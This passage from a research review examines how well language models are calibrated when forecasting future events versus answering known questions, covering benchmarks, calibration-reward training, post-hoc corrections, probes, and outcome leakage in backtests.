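A model might be well calibrated about elections but badly calibrated about technology. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested this on questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold covering January to July 2025. They started with about 10,000 questions, discarded those that no outsider could forecast (such as a daily coin flip), and drew a sample of 150, with 25 in each of six topics. Four models answered each question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. The table gives ECE for two of the models.

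| Topic | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Politics | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Finance | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Technology | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Sports | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Adding news changed mean ECE little, from 0.19 to 0.20 for GPT-5 and from 0.24 to 0.25 for Claude. It helped in some cases and misled the models in others. One question asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications in March. When given news snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model changed its answer to "no".

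Twenty-five questions are too few to rank the topics. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.15 by chance if its 25 forecasts fell evenly into five bins, so most of the differences in the table could be noise. The geopolitics questions may also have been easier, since all four models answered at least 84% of them correctly.

The other two models' scores seem to be affected by the same confusion as KalshiBench. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but has a Brier score of 0.40. For that score to be correct, its average confidence would have to be below 50% in answers it had chosen as more likely. Karkar and Chopra define the confidence number as the probability of "yes", but in several of the responses they print, a model that answers "no" gives its confidence in "no".

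The ranking of topics is not stable in larger samples either. Sports was one of Claude Opus 4.5's better topics on KalshiBench, with a Brier score of 0.193. Three of the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested on Polymarket questions had similar sports scores, from 0.195 to 0.205, but sports was their worst topic among those with a reasonable number of questions. Its rank changed because the other topics differed in difficulty. On one set of 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and its successor Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. It would therefore be unwise to trust a model on a topic because an earlier version did well there.

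### FOReCAst

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FOReCAst*, built a benchmark specifically to test confidence in forecasts. It has 2,256 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts. Most ask whether something will happen, and the rest ask when or how much. The benchmark is often cited in discussions of calibration, but it measures something different from calibration as defined here. Its version of the Brier score compares a model's confidence with a target derived from the human crowd. If the crowd's final probability for the correct outcome was P, the target is

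C = σ(log₂(2P)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A crowd forecast of 50% gives a target of 0.5, but a crowd that was certain and right gives a target of only σ(1), or 0.73. A model that was also certain and right would therefore lose points for overconfidence.

Yuan and colleagues tested models that were small and already old at the time, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with at most about seven billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current models. They took confidence from the models' internal probabilities because most of the models could not state a sensible percentage. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-2 XL was right 67% of the time with a modified Brier score of 0.45, and OLMo-7B-Instruct was right 65% of the time with a score of 0.38. Neither larger size nor a more recent training cutoff reliably helped. The method of combining a model's answers mattered more. With the same ten outputs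 per question, LLaMA-7B's score ranged from 0.29 to 0.62 depending on the method.

### Newer models

Some tests from 2026 found underconfident models. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents built on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok forecast all 104 matches before kick-off. The team each agent favoured won more often than the agent had predicted. Gemini had the lowest ECE (0.068) but the worst Brier score, and Claude had the highest ECE (0.116). Favourites also did better than the betting odds implied, so the agents may have been suitably cautious and the tournament unusually predictable. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence, but it averaged the probabilities of seven models, which may have cancelled their individual errors.

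*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models how likely late-stage cancer trials were to be completed. About 75% were, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still beat the base rate, with Brier scores of 0.101 to 0.130 against 0.193 for the base rate, though leaked outcomes may have helped them. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223. Recalibration lowered its score to 0.148, better than the base rate, so its forecasts contained useful information even though they were too extreme.

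In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,367 live events and also found small calibration errors. They gave every model the current market prices along with the news, so a model could look well calibrated just by repeating well-calibrated prices.

Models are therefore not always overconfident about future events. Football matches and clinical trials have long records of comparable cases, which many market questions lack. In football, for example, how often favourites win is a good starting point for a forecast.

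### The same questions before and after the cutoff

Most comparisons between known answers and future events change the questions as well as the date. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, used the same types of question for both. They turned 4,760 scientific advances, published between January 2024 and March 2026, into several types of question. Multiple-choice questions asked which of four approaches would achieve a certain result. Yes-or-no questions asked whether a result would appear by a given date, and some of them changed a detail of the real result to make the claim false. On a sample of 500 advances, they measured ECE separately for those published before and after each model's cutoff, without giving the models access to search.

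| Model | Multiple choice, before → after | Real results, before → after | Altered results, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.338 → 0.211 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.401 → 0.448 | 0.187 → 0.193 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.252 → 0.332 | 0.215 → 0.221 | 0.497 → 0.564 |

For GPT-5.4 and Claude, calibration depended much more on the type of question than on the date. Both were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and much worse on yes-or-no questions, both before and after the training cutoff. The multiple-choice questions presuppose that the advance happens and ask only how, so a model can rely on its knowledge of the science. For the yes-or-no questions, it also needs a sense of how often such results appear.

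This result is limited in two ways. First, the models did not seem to remember papers published before their training cutoffs. GPT-5.4 got only 49% of the yes-or-no questions about those papers right. Second, an altered claim counts as false because it differs from one paper's result, even though another team may have shown it to be true. People could answer many of the questions, at least in AI research. Those who received the same background material as GPT-4o got 73% of the yes-or-no questions in that field right, compared with 52.5% for the model.

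### Individual models on both kinds of test

Two pairs of Claude models appear in both ConfidenceBench and the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, so we can check whether a gain on questions with known answers came with a gain in forecasting events. The skill scores below, calculated from the ConfidenceBench results, are again relative to a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy.

| Upgrade | ConfidenceBench ECE | ConfidenceBench skill score | Polymarket Brier score |
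|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.6 | 0.124 → 0.069 | 0.13 → 0.44 | 0.183 → 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 0.110 → 0.096 | 0.11 → 0.32 | 0.186 → 0.189 |

Both newer models were much better at judging their own answers, but neither was better at forecasting. On the questions that both Opus models answered, Opus 4.6 was worse by 0.009, a small but statistically significant difference. Some outcomes may have been in the newer models' training data, which would have given them an advantage. Li and colleagues counted everything that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as after the cutoff, but they list cutoffs of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6.

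This evidence covers only two upgrades from one company, and a Brier score on events measures both calibration and discrimination. The models also had no access to news. Qin and Andriushchenko let models use a search tool and found that newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave better-calibrated ranges than their predecessors, although better use of the tool could explain some of the improvement.

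For other models the comparison is looser:

| Model | ECE on ConfidenceBench | Result on later events |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.067 to 0.078 | ECE 0.19 on market questions, averaged over six topics |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.141 | ECE 0.120 on KalshiBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.110 | 90% ranges contained 68% of true values |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.069 | 90% ranges contained 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.086 | 90% ranges contained 79% |

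The two columns measure different things, because stating confidence in an answer, estimating the probability of an event and giving a range for a quantity are separate judgements. The tests also have different numbers of questions, which changes how much of the ECE is due to chance, and only some let the models read the news.

The ECE can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slightly better ECE on events than on known answers, even though its confidence was less useful on events. On ConfidenceBench, its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with a skill score of 0.22. On KalshiBench, it scored 0.227, where lower is better, and a constant 69% confidence in its answers would have scored slightly better, at 0.213.

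The direction of the error can change too. On ConfidenceBench, Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, but its ranges for future quantities were too narrow, which means it was overconfident. A correction fitted to its underconfident answers would make those ranges even narrower.

Some evidence links what a model remembers to how well it forecasts. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1,300 resolved Polymarket questions and 1,350 open ones. For each forecast, they checked how well the model remembered the ten most similar past questions. Forecasts were worst when the model misremembered those outcomes. When it had no memory of them, the increase in error was only about a third as large. A model that can detect gaps in its memory may therefore forecast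 better, which is the best reason in these studies to expect some carry-over. But the open questions had no outcomes yet, so Bhaskara and colleagues had to score those forecasts by their distance from the market price. They also note that gaps in the training data could cause both the false memories and the poor forecasts.

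## Does calibration training in one domain improve the other?

Training a model to make calibrated forecasts has improved its calibration on questions with known answers. The opposite direction, training on questions with known answers to improve calibration on forecasts, matters more for whether benchmark gains carry over, but it is largely untested. Related experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the training changed and on whether the new questions ask for the same kind of probability as the training questions.

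### How a calibration reward works

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed training models with a reward that depends on their stated confidence. The model answers a question and gives a probability q that its answer is right. It then earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if the answer is wrong

This equals one point for a right answer minus the Brier score of the stated probability. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

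p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If it has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 when it says 60% and only 0.24 when it says 95%. A model that states the true probability gets p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for a right answer, the reward would be only the negative Brier score, and a model could get a perfect result by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

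During training, the model writes several attempts at each question, and the training program makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. A wrong answer with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81 and the same answer with 30% confidence gets −0.09, so the less confident attempt becomes more likely.

Wu and colleagues first stated a confidence threshold in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match it, but their model's rate of "I don't know" answers hardly changed with the threshold. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives exactly the formula above once the penalties are rescaled.

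The same reward is noisier on future events than on known answers. A model that gives a 1/6 chance of rolling a six is right, but whenever a six comes up, an attempt that gave it a 100% chance earns a higher reward. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, simulated the problem with school mathematics questions whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model earned a reward for getting close to the answer. For another, Levy treated the answer as the percentage chance of an event, drew at random whether it happened, and rewarded the model for getting close to 100 if it did and 0 if it didn't. With one set of random outcomes, the second model's results were closer to the first model's, but with another they were closer to those of a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. The model used had only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or more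 questions may reduce the problem. Still, known answers offer a cleaner and faster training signal, so it would be very useful if calibration learned from them carried over to forecasts.

### From forecasts to known answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment, described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They built OpenForesight, a set of 52,183 forecasting questions, from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and a second discarded the unclear ones and rewrote those that gave away the answer. The questions are free-form, such as who will become prime minister of a country by a certain date, and most answers are names of people or places.

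Chandak and colleagues created OpenForecaster-8B by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these questions and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model could read up to five news passages per question, all from at least a month before the question resolved.

Chandak and colleagues also compared three rewards on 207 separate questions. Rewarding only right answers made calibration so poor that the model would have scored better by giving every answer 0% confidence. The calibration reward fixed this, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. This reward gives little incentive to find the right answer when confidence is low. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01, a difference of only 0.2. They therefore added one point for a right answer, which raises the difference to 1.2. The extra point doesn't depend on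 the stated probability, so the model still does best by reporting its true confidence. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose with no loss in the calibration score.

The final test used 302 questions from five news outlets that had supplied no training questions, and all of them resolved between May and August 2025. OpenForecaster-8B had a better combined score for accuracy and calibration than GPT-OSS-120B, a model fifteen times its size, though several larger models answered more questions correctly.

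Chandak and colleagues then tested their news-trained model, without news articles, on three benchmarks with known answers: SimpleQA (trivia), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Its calibration improved on all three, so gains from training on news events can carry over to questions with known answers.

It is less clear what carried over. The improvement may have little to do with forecasting, because any training with a calibration reward teaches an overconfident model to lower its confidence. The experiment did not include a comparison model trained with the same reward on trivia, which would have shown whether forecasting questions add anything. A general drop in confidence would also improve calibration without improving discrimination, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A uniform drop is a less convincing explanation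 for the gains on all three benchmarks, because they differ greatly in difficulty for a small model, but only a measure of discrimination could rule it out.

Some of the answers to the training questions may also have been in Qwen3's pretraining data. The model usually responds as if 2024 were in the future, but its developers have not published a knowledge cutoff, and they released it in April 2025, the month in which the training questions end.

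### When the form of the question changes

In a separate comparison, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on equal numbers of free-form questions, yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Manifold, or a mixture of the two. The score in the table is the calibration reward, so higher is better.

| Training questions | Score on free-form forecasts | Yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
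| None | −0.009 | – |
| 20,000 free-form | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 20,000 yes-or-no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training on free-form forecasts did not help with yes-or-no forecasts, and training on yes-or-no forecasts barely helped with free-form ones. All the questions were about world events, so the difference in form was enough to prevent most of the benefit from carrying over.

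In a free-form forecast, as in a SimpleQA answer, the model estimates the chance that its own answer is right, whereas in a yes-or-no forecast it estimates how likely a stated event is. OpenForecaster's training on future events may have led to gains on SimpleQA, where the answers are already known, because both tasks involve the same kind of probability.

One of the model's weaknesses after training fits this explanation. Chandak and colleagues checked whether its long-range forecasts were consistent with each other, and results improved on most of the checks. But its probabilities for an event and its opposite became less consistent, with the inconsistency score rising from 0.043 to 0.063.

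OpenForecaster-8B did better than DeepSeek-R1 on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, after training that included 2,000 such questions. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, nobody has tested whether the model's gains carry over to trading with real money or to tournaments against experts.

### From known answers to future events

To test whether calibration training on benchmarks improves calibration in forecasting, a researcher would train a model with a calibration reward on questions with known answers, changing nothing else, and then measure its calibration on events after its knowledge cutoff. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. The closest ones train on one set of questions with known answers and test on another.

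Wu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on mathematics alone and compared their confidence on SimpleQA. They trained one with the calibration reward and used the percentage it stated as its confidence. They trained the other on right-or-wrong rewards and used the prediction of its critic, a second network that some training methods use to predict how much reward an answer will earn.

| Confidence on SimpleQA | Right answers (%) | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
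|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 6.2 | 0.821 | 0.56 | 0.762 |
| Stated, after calibration reward | 5.8 | 0.459 | 0.70 | 0.341 |
| Critic | 3.1 | 0.665 | 0.73 | 0.525 |

The calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell by almost half even though the model gave slightly fewer right answers, so extra knowledge cannot explain the gain. A uniform drop in confidence cannot explain it either, because that would have left the AUROC at 0.56. The model had learned something from mathematics about when to state lower confidence, and this carried over to factual questions.

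The remaining error is very large. The model was right about 6% of the time, but its average confidence was roughly 50%. A constant confidence of 6% would have given a Brier score of about 0.05. Wu and colleagues describe the model's calibration error as comparable to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was about equal to Gemini's, but Grok-4's was much lower.

On BeyondAIME's mathematics problems, the critic had by far the lowest calibration error, at 0.061 compared with 0.177 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA the order reversed because the critic's probabilities were much too high, although it still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did. A method can therefore keep its discrimination in a new domain while losing its calibration, and the best-calibrated method in the training domain may not be the best calibrated elsewhere.

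*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports a clearer failure. Kale tested five open models on nine datasets covering factual recall, logic and mathematics. For each model, one small predictor used the model's internal state after answering to estimate whether the answer was right. A second learned to match that estimate using only the internal state before answering. Kale compared the second predictor with a simpler one trained directly on whether the answers were right.

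With 500 training examples, the second predictor had an average ECE of 0.27 on new datasets in the same domain, compared with 0.31 for the simpler one. Across domains, for example from facts to mathematics, both predictors had an ECE between 0.55 and 0.63, and the second did better at only three of the seven training sizes. Kale had balanced the datasets so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right, which means a constant forecast of 50% would have had an ECE of at most 0.15. Both predictors had a higher ECE than this even within their own domain, and a much higher one outside it, although a constant forecast gives no information about which answers are more likely to be right.

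The two studies used different methods, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues changed the model and let it state its own confidence, whereas Kale left the model unchanged and fitted a predictor to patterns in its internal state. Those patterns may indicate different things when the model multiplies numbers than when it recalls a capital city. The critic's poor calibration on SimpleQA is consistent with this. Neither study tested forecasts of future events, and if calibration is hard to transfer from facts to mathematics, there is little reason to assume that it will transfer easily from either of them to predicting elections.

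### Corrections that fail on new questions

Developers can also correct a model's forecasts afterwards without changing the model. These corrections are easy to test on new kinds of events, and some made calibration worse.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, fitted several corrections using Metaculus and Polymarket questions. They tested the corrections on 1,614 later questions from the same two sites and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which had supplied no training data. Two of the corrections were standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression replaces each stated probability with an observed frequency while keeping the forecasts in the same order.

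Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, is a small language model that takes the question and the larger model's forecast as input. It outputs a beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 set by two numbers, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the corrected forecast, and the width shows how unsure the calibrator is. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but the second is much wider. Training on outcomes alone can't teach the calibrator which of the two to choose, because the score for an outcome depends only on the mean. They therefore also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on Polymarket. In practice, they combined five such curves.

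The table shows the ECE for two models. The "forecasting-trained" versions are OpenForecaster-8B and Future-as-a-label-32B, which was trained on 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news articles.

| Forecasts | Qwen3-32B, familiar sites | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | Qwen3-8B, familiar sites | Qwen3-8B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.146 |
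| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| Forecasting-trained version | 0.046 | 0.159 | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

Both standard corrections worked on the familiar sites but made the Kalshi forecasts worse. A probable cause is that a different share of questions resolve yes on Kalshi, since the corrections apply one fixed adjustment to every question.

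The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator can adjust each forecast according to what the question is about. When Dai and colleagues gave it only the question, without the larger model's forecast, it reached a Brier score of 0.140 on the familiar sites, compared with 0.158 for Qwen3-32B's own forecasts. Its AUROC was 0.65, about the same as Qwen3-32B's 0.66. The calibrator, which has one billion parameters, had apparently learned how often different kinds of event happen, and this knowledge was still useful on Kalshi. There it mainly improved calibration, and Qwen3-32B's AUROC rose only from 0.651 to 0.658.

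The two forecasting-trained models had opposite results on Kalshi. OpenForecaster-8B was still better calibrated than the model it was trained from. Future-as-a-label-32B, which previously had less than half the calibration error of its untrained version, had one and a half times as much on Kalshi. Its AUROC also fell slightly. The two models differ in many ways, including size and amount of training, but one possible explanation is that a model trained only on yes-or-no questions can raise its reward by learning what share of them resolve yes, and that share may differ on a new site. Free-form questions, which made up almost all of OpenForecaster's training, have no such share to learn.

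*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test of corrections on unfamiliar questions. It changes how a system arrives at a forecast without training the forecasting model. A language model extracts causes and effects from dated documents and links them into chains that lead to the event. All but the direct causes lose weight as they age. CHAIN drops chains that largely repeat others, so that several reports of one fact don't count as separate evidence. It then blends the result with the model's own forecast, relying more on the chains when there are many strong ones on both sides of the question.

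Liu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets they had set aside as unfamiliar: clinical trials, golf, KalshiBench and FOReCAst. All four are about events, so the test does not measure transfer between forecasting and questions with known answers. The table gives the average ECE.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct forecast | 0.177 | 0.143 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.118 | 0.093 |
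| Platt scaling | 0.338 | 0.303 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.337 | 0.296 |
| CHAIN | 0.081 | 0.069 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression roughly doubled the error, while temperature scaling reduced it. Temperature scaling helps whenever the model is overconfident on both the old and the new questions. Platt scaling also shifts all forecasts in the same direction, either towards yes or towards no, and here it seems to have shifted them much too far. After Platt scaling, the two models had identical accuracy on each of the four datasets. Their accuracy on KalshiBench was 39.8%, and about 40% of KalshiBench questions resolve yes, so Platt scaling had apparently pushed every forecast above 50%.

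CHAIN's lead over the better corrections is less certain. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per dataset. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an ECE of roughly 0.07 to 0.09 by chance, about the same as CHAIN's. Conformal adjustment, a simpler method, came close to CHAIN, with ECEs of 0.096 and 0.095. Chance cannot explain the failure of Platt scaling, however, because its error was several times larger.

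Training on forecasts works more reliably when the test questions resemble the training questions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an open Qwen model on about 2,100 forecasting questions and cut its calibration error by 30% to 40%, from 0.099 to 0.065 when the model could see the market price and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it had neither the price nor a search tool. *FutureWorld* (2026) used a negative Brier score as the reward on live questions, and accuracy generally rose over eight days of training. Neither result measures calibration on questions with known answers, but both show that models can learn calibration from events despite the noise that hindered Levy's small model.

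### Reading confidence from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and predicts whether its answer will be right. If the activations contain a general signal of how reliable the model's answers are, and the model's stated percentages distort that signal, a probe might recover it.

Sarfati and colleagues tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. On OpenForesight questions, the model was right about 37% of the time, but its stated confidence was about 50%. At 93% stated confidence, it was right 70% of the time. A probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The AUROC was practically the same for both, at 0.76, so the probe was better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

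The probe reduced calibration error less on questions from unfamiliar sources. It more than halved the error on OpenForesight, but reduced it by only 28% on questions from a sports outlet (from 0.089 to 0.064) and by 21% on questions from Al Jazeera (from 0.178 to 0.140). On test questions similar to the training questions, probes for two other models lowered the error from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

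Sarfati and colleagues also tested probes on mathematics. For an ordinary Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on one collection of problems had an ECE of 0.083 on harder competition problems, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative. For a version already trained for calibration, recalibrating the stated confidence worked slightly better than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. They trained the mathematics probes separately from the forecasting probes and did not report running a mathematics probe on forecasts, which would have tested transfer from mathematics to forecasting with little extra work.

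Two of their other findings give reason to doubt that it would have worked. Eternis-Forecaster 8B answered at least 86% of questions correctly when the news passages in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and at most 33% when they did not. A larger version, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, stated almost the same confidence when it had to answer immediately as when it could reason first. Confidence in a forecast may therefore depend largely on whether the articles contain a plausible answer. Confidence in a mathematical solution has to depend on something else, such as whether the steps are consistent.

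### Why some gains carried over

The Qwen models in the OpenForesight and mathematics experiments were overconfident before training. Learning to state lower percentages helps on any subject where a model is still overconfident, so it is the easiest part of calibration to transfer. Temperature scaling transfers more easily than Platt scaling for the same reason. But learning to state lower percentages in one domain only helps in the other if the model is miscalibrated in the same direction in both, which was not true of Claude Opus 4.6. The models trained in these experiments were also all small or medium-sized, and the best current models have less overconfidence to remove.

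The failures mostly involved methods that had learned something specific to their training questions. Platt scaling carried over a tendency towards yes or no from those questions, and Kale's predictors relied on internal patterns that did not have the same meaning in another domain. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator also learned specifics, but it learned them for many kinds of question and could identify which kind it was given.

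If this explanation is right, calibration training on questions with known answers should help more with free-form forecasts, such as who will win an election, than with yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether a certain candidate will win. Yes-or-no forecasts require estimating base rates, which trivia questions don't train. Most questions in prediction markets and forecasting tournaments are yes-or-no.

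## How do leaked outcomes inflate tests on past events?

In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already settled, as if from an earlier date. KalshiBench and the OpenForesight test were both backtests. The alternative is a live test, in which researchers record forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and then wait, often for months, for the results. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. A backtest gives a score the same day and lets researchers compare old and new models on the same questions.

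A test on past events, or backtest, only works if the outcomes stay hidden from the forecaster. Leakage occurs when information about an outcome reaches the forecaster, whether through the model's memory, its search tool or the question itself. Leaks improve Brier scores and can also hide overconfidence.

### Knowledge past the stated cutoff

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, but they don't promise that the training data contain nothing later. Paleka and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model reported no meeting. When told in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

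Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, tested models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. They plotted each model's accuracy by month to find the month when it settled at a lower level. The stated cutoffs were February 2026 for GPT-5.6-Sol and April 2026 for GPT-6-Astra, but neither model's accuracy settled at the lower level until June. For Gemini-3.8-Flash and two Claude Haiku models, the measured month matched the stated one. Even a matching date can mislead. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the date for Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. A researcher who relied on the earlier date would count events from the next five months as future events, though the model may have trained on them.

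Asking a model for its training cutoff is no more reliable. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found that its answers reflected news until late 2024.

Some researchers instead tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a specified date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. The models had much better Brier scores on questions that resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067), although 98.8% of their written explanations did not mention events after the specified date. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

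### Search results from the future

Most forecasting systems search for news, and in a backtest the search must return only what existed on the forecast date. Google and DuckDuckGo both offer date filters, but the filters let later information through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check about 100 pages for each of roughly 390 Metaculus questions. With Google's filter, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major clue from after the date limit, and 41% had a page that gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The model gave the same rating as human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of its errors were small.

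Pages leak in several ways:

- **Updates.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Sidebars.** An article from 2016 appeared beside a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- **Omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

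Even a correctly dated page can leak information by appearing near the top of the results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, a topic that had little to do with that date until the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Search engines rank old pages with current algorithms, so later events can affect which pages a forecaster sees. Paleka and colleagues think this probably explains the results, but they cannot prove it because nobody can rerun the search with the 2018 version of Google.

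### Questions that give away the answer

Prediction markets and tournaments supply too few questions for some purposes, so researchers have language models write more from news articles. But news mostly reports things that happened. For example, a dataset by Dai, Teehan and Ren includes a question about whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless a body had been found there.

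To measure how much such questions reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer them without any news. It was right on more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions from this dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which people wrote before the events, reveal much less through their wording, and the model was right on only 55% and 59% of them, respectively.

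Chandak and colleagues had the same problem when they built OpenForesight. They told the question-writing model not to reveal the answers, but more than 40% of the draft questions they selected contained the answer word for word. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, while training it on the same number of questions with the leaks removed made it better. The model trained on unfiltered questions had probably learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there.

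A well-written question can still leak its answer through logic, because a backtest only includes questions whose answers are already known. For example, a question written in 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, which she would have reached in 2026. If the question appears in a backtest in 2025, the answer must be "no", since a "yes" could not be confirmed until 2026. A forecaster that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work this out without knowing anything about her health.

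Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way and required no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial to forecast given that they had resolved by August 2024. Paleka and colleagues do not have proof that models used these clues. The remedy is to include a question only if its answer would be known by the date of the test, whatever the outcome.

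### How much leakage improves scores

El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. With only leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages at all. With only pages that contained major clues or the answer, it was 0.108. This is close to a worst case because they chose questions for which the search had found the answer and left out the clean pages that would normally dilute the leaked information.

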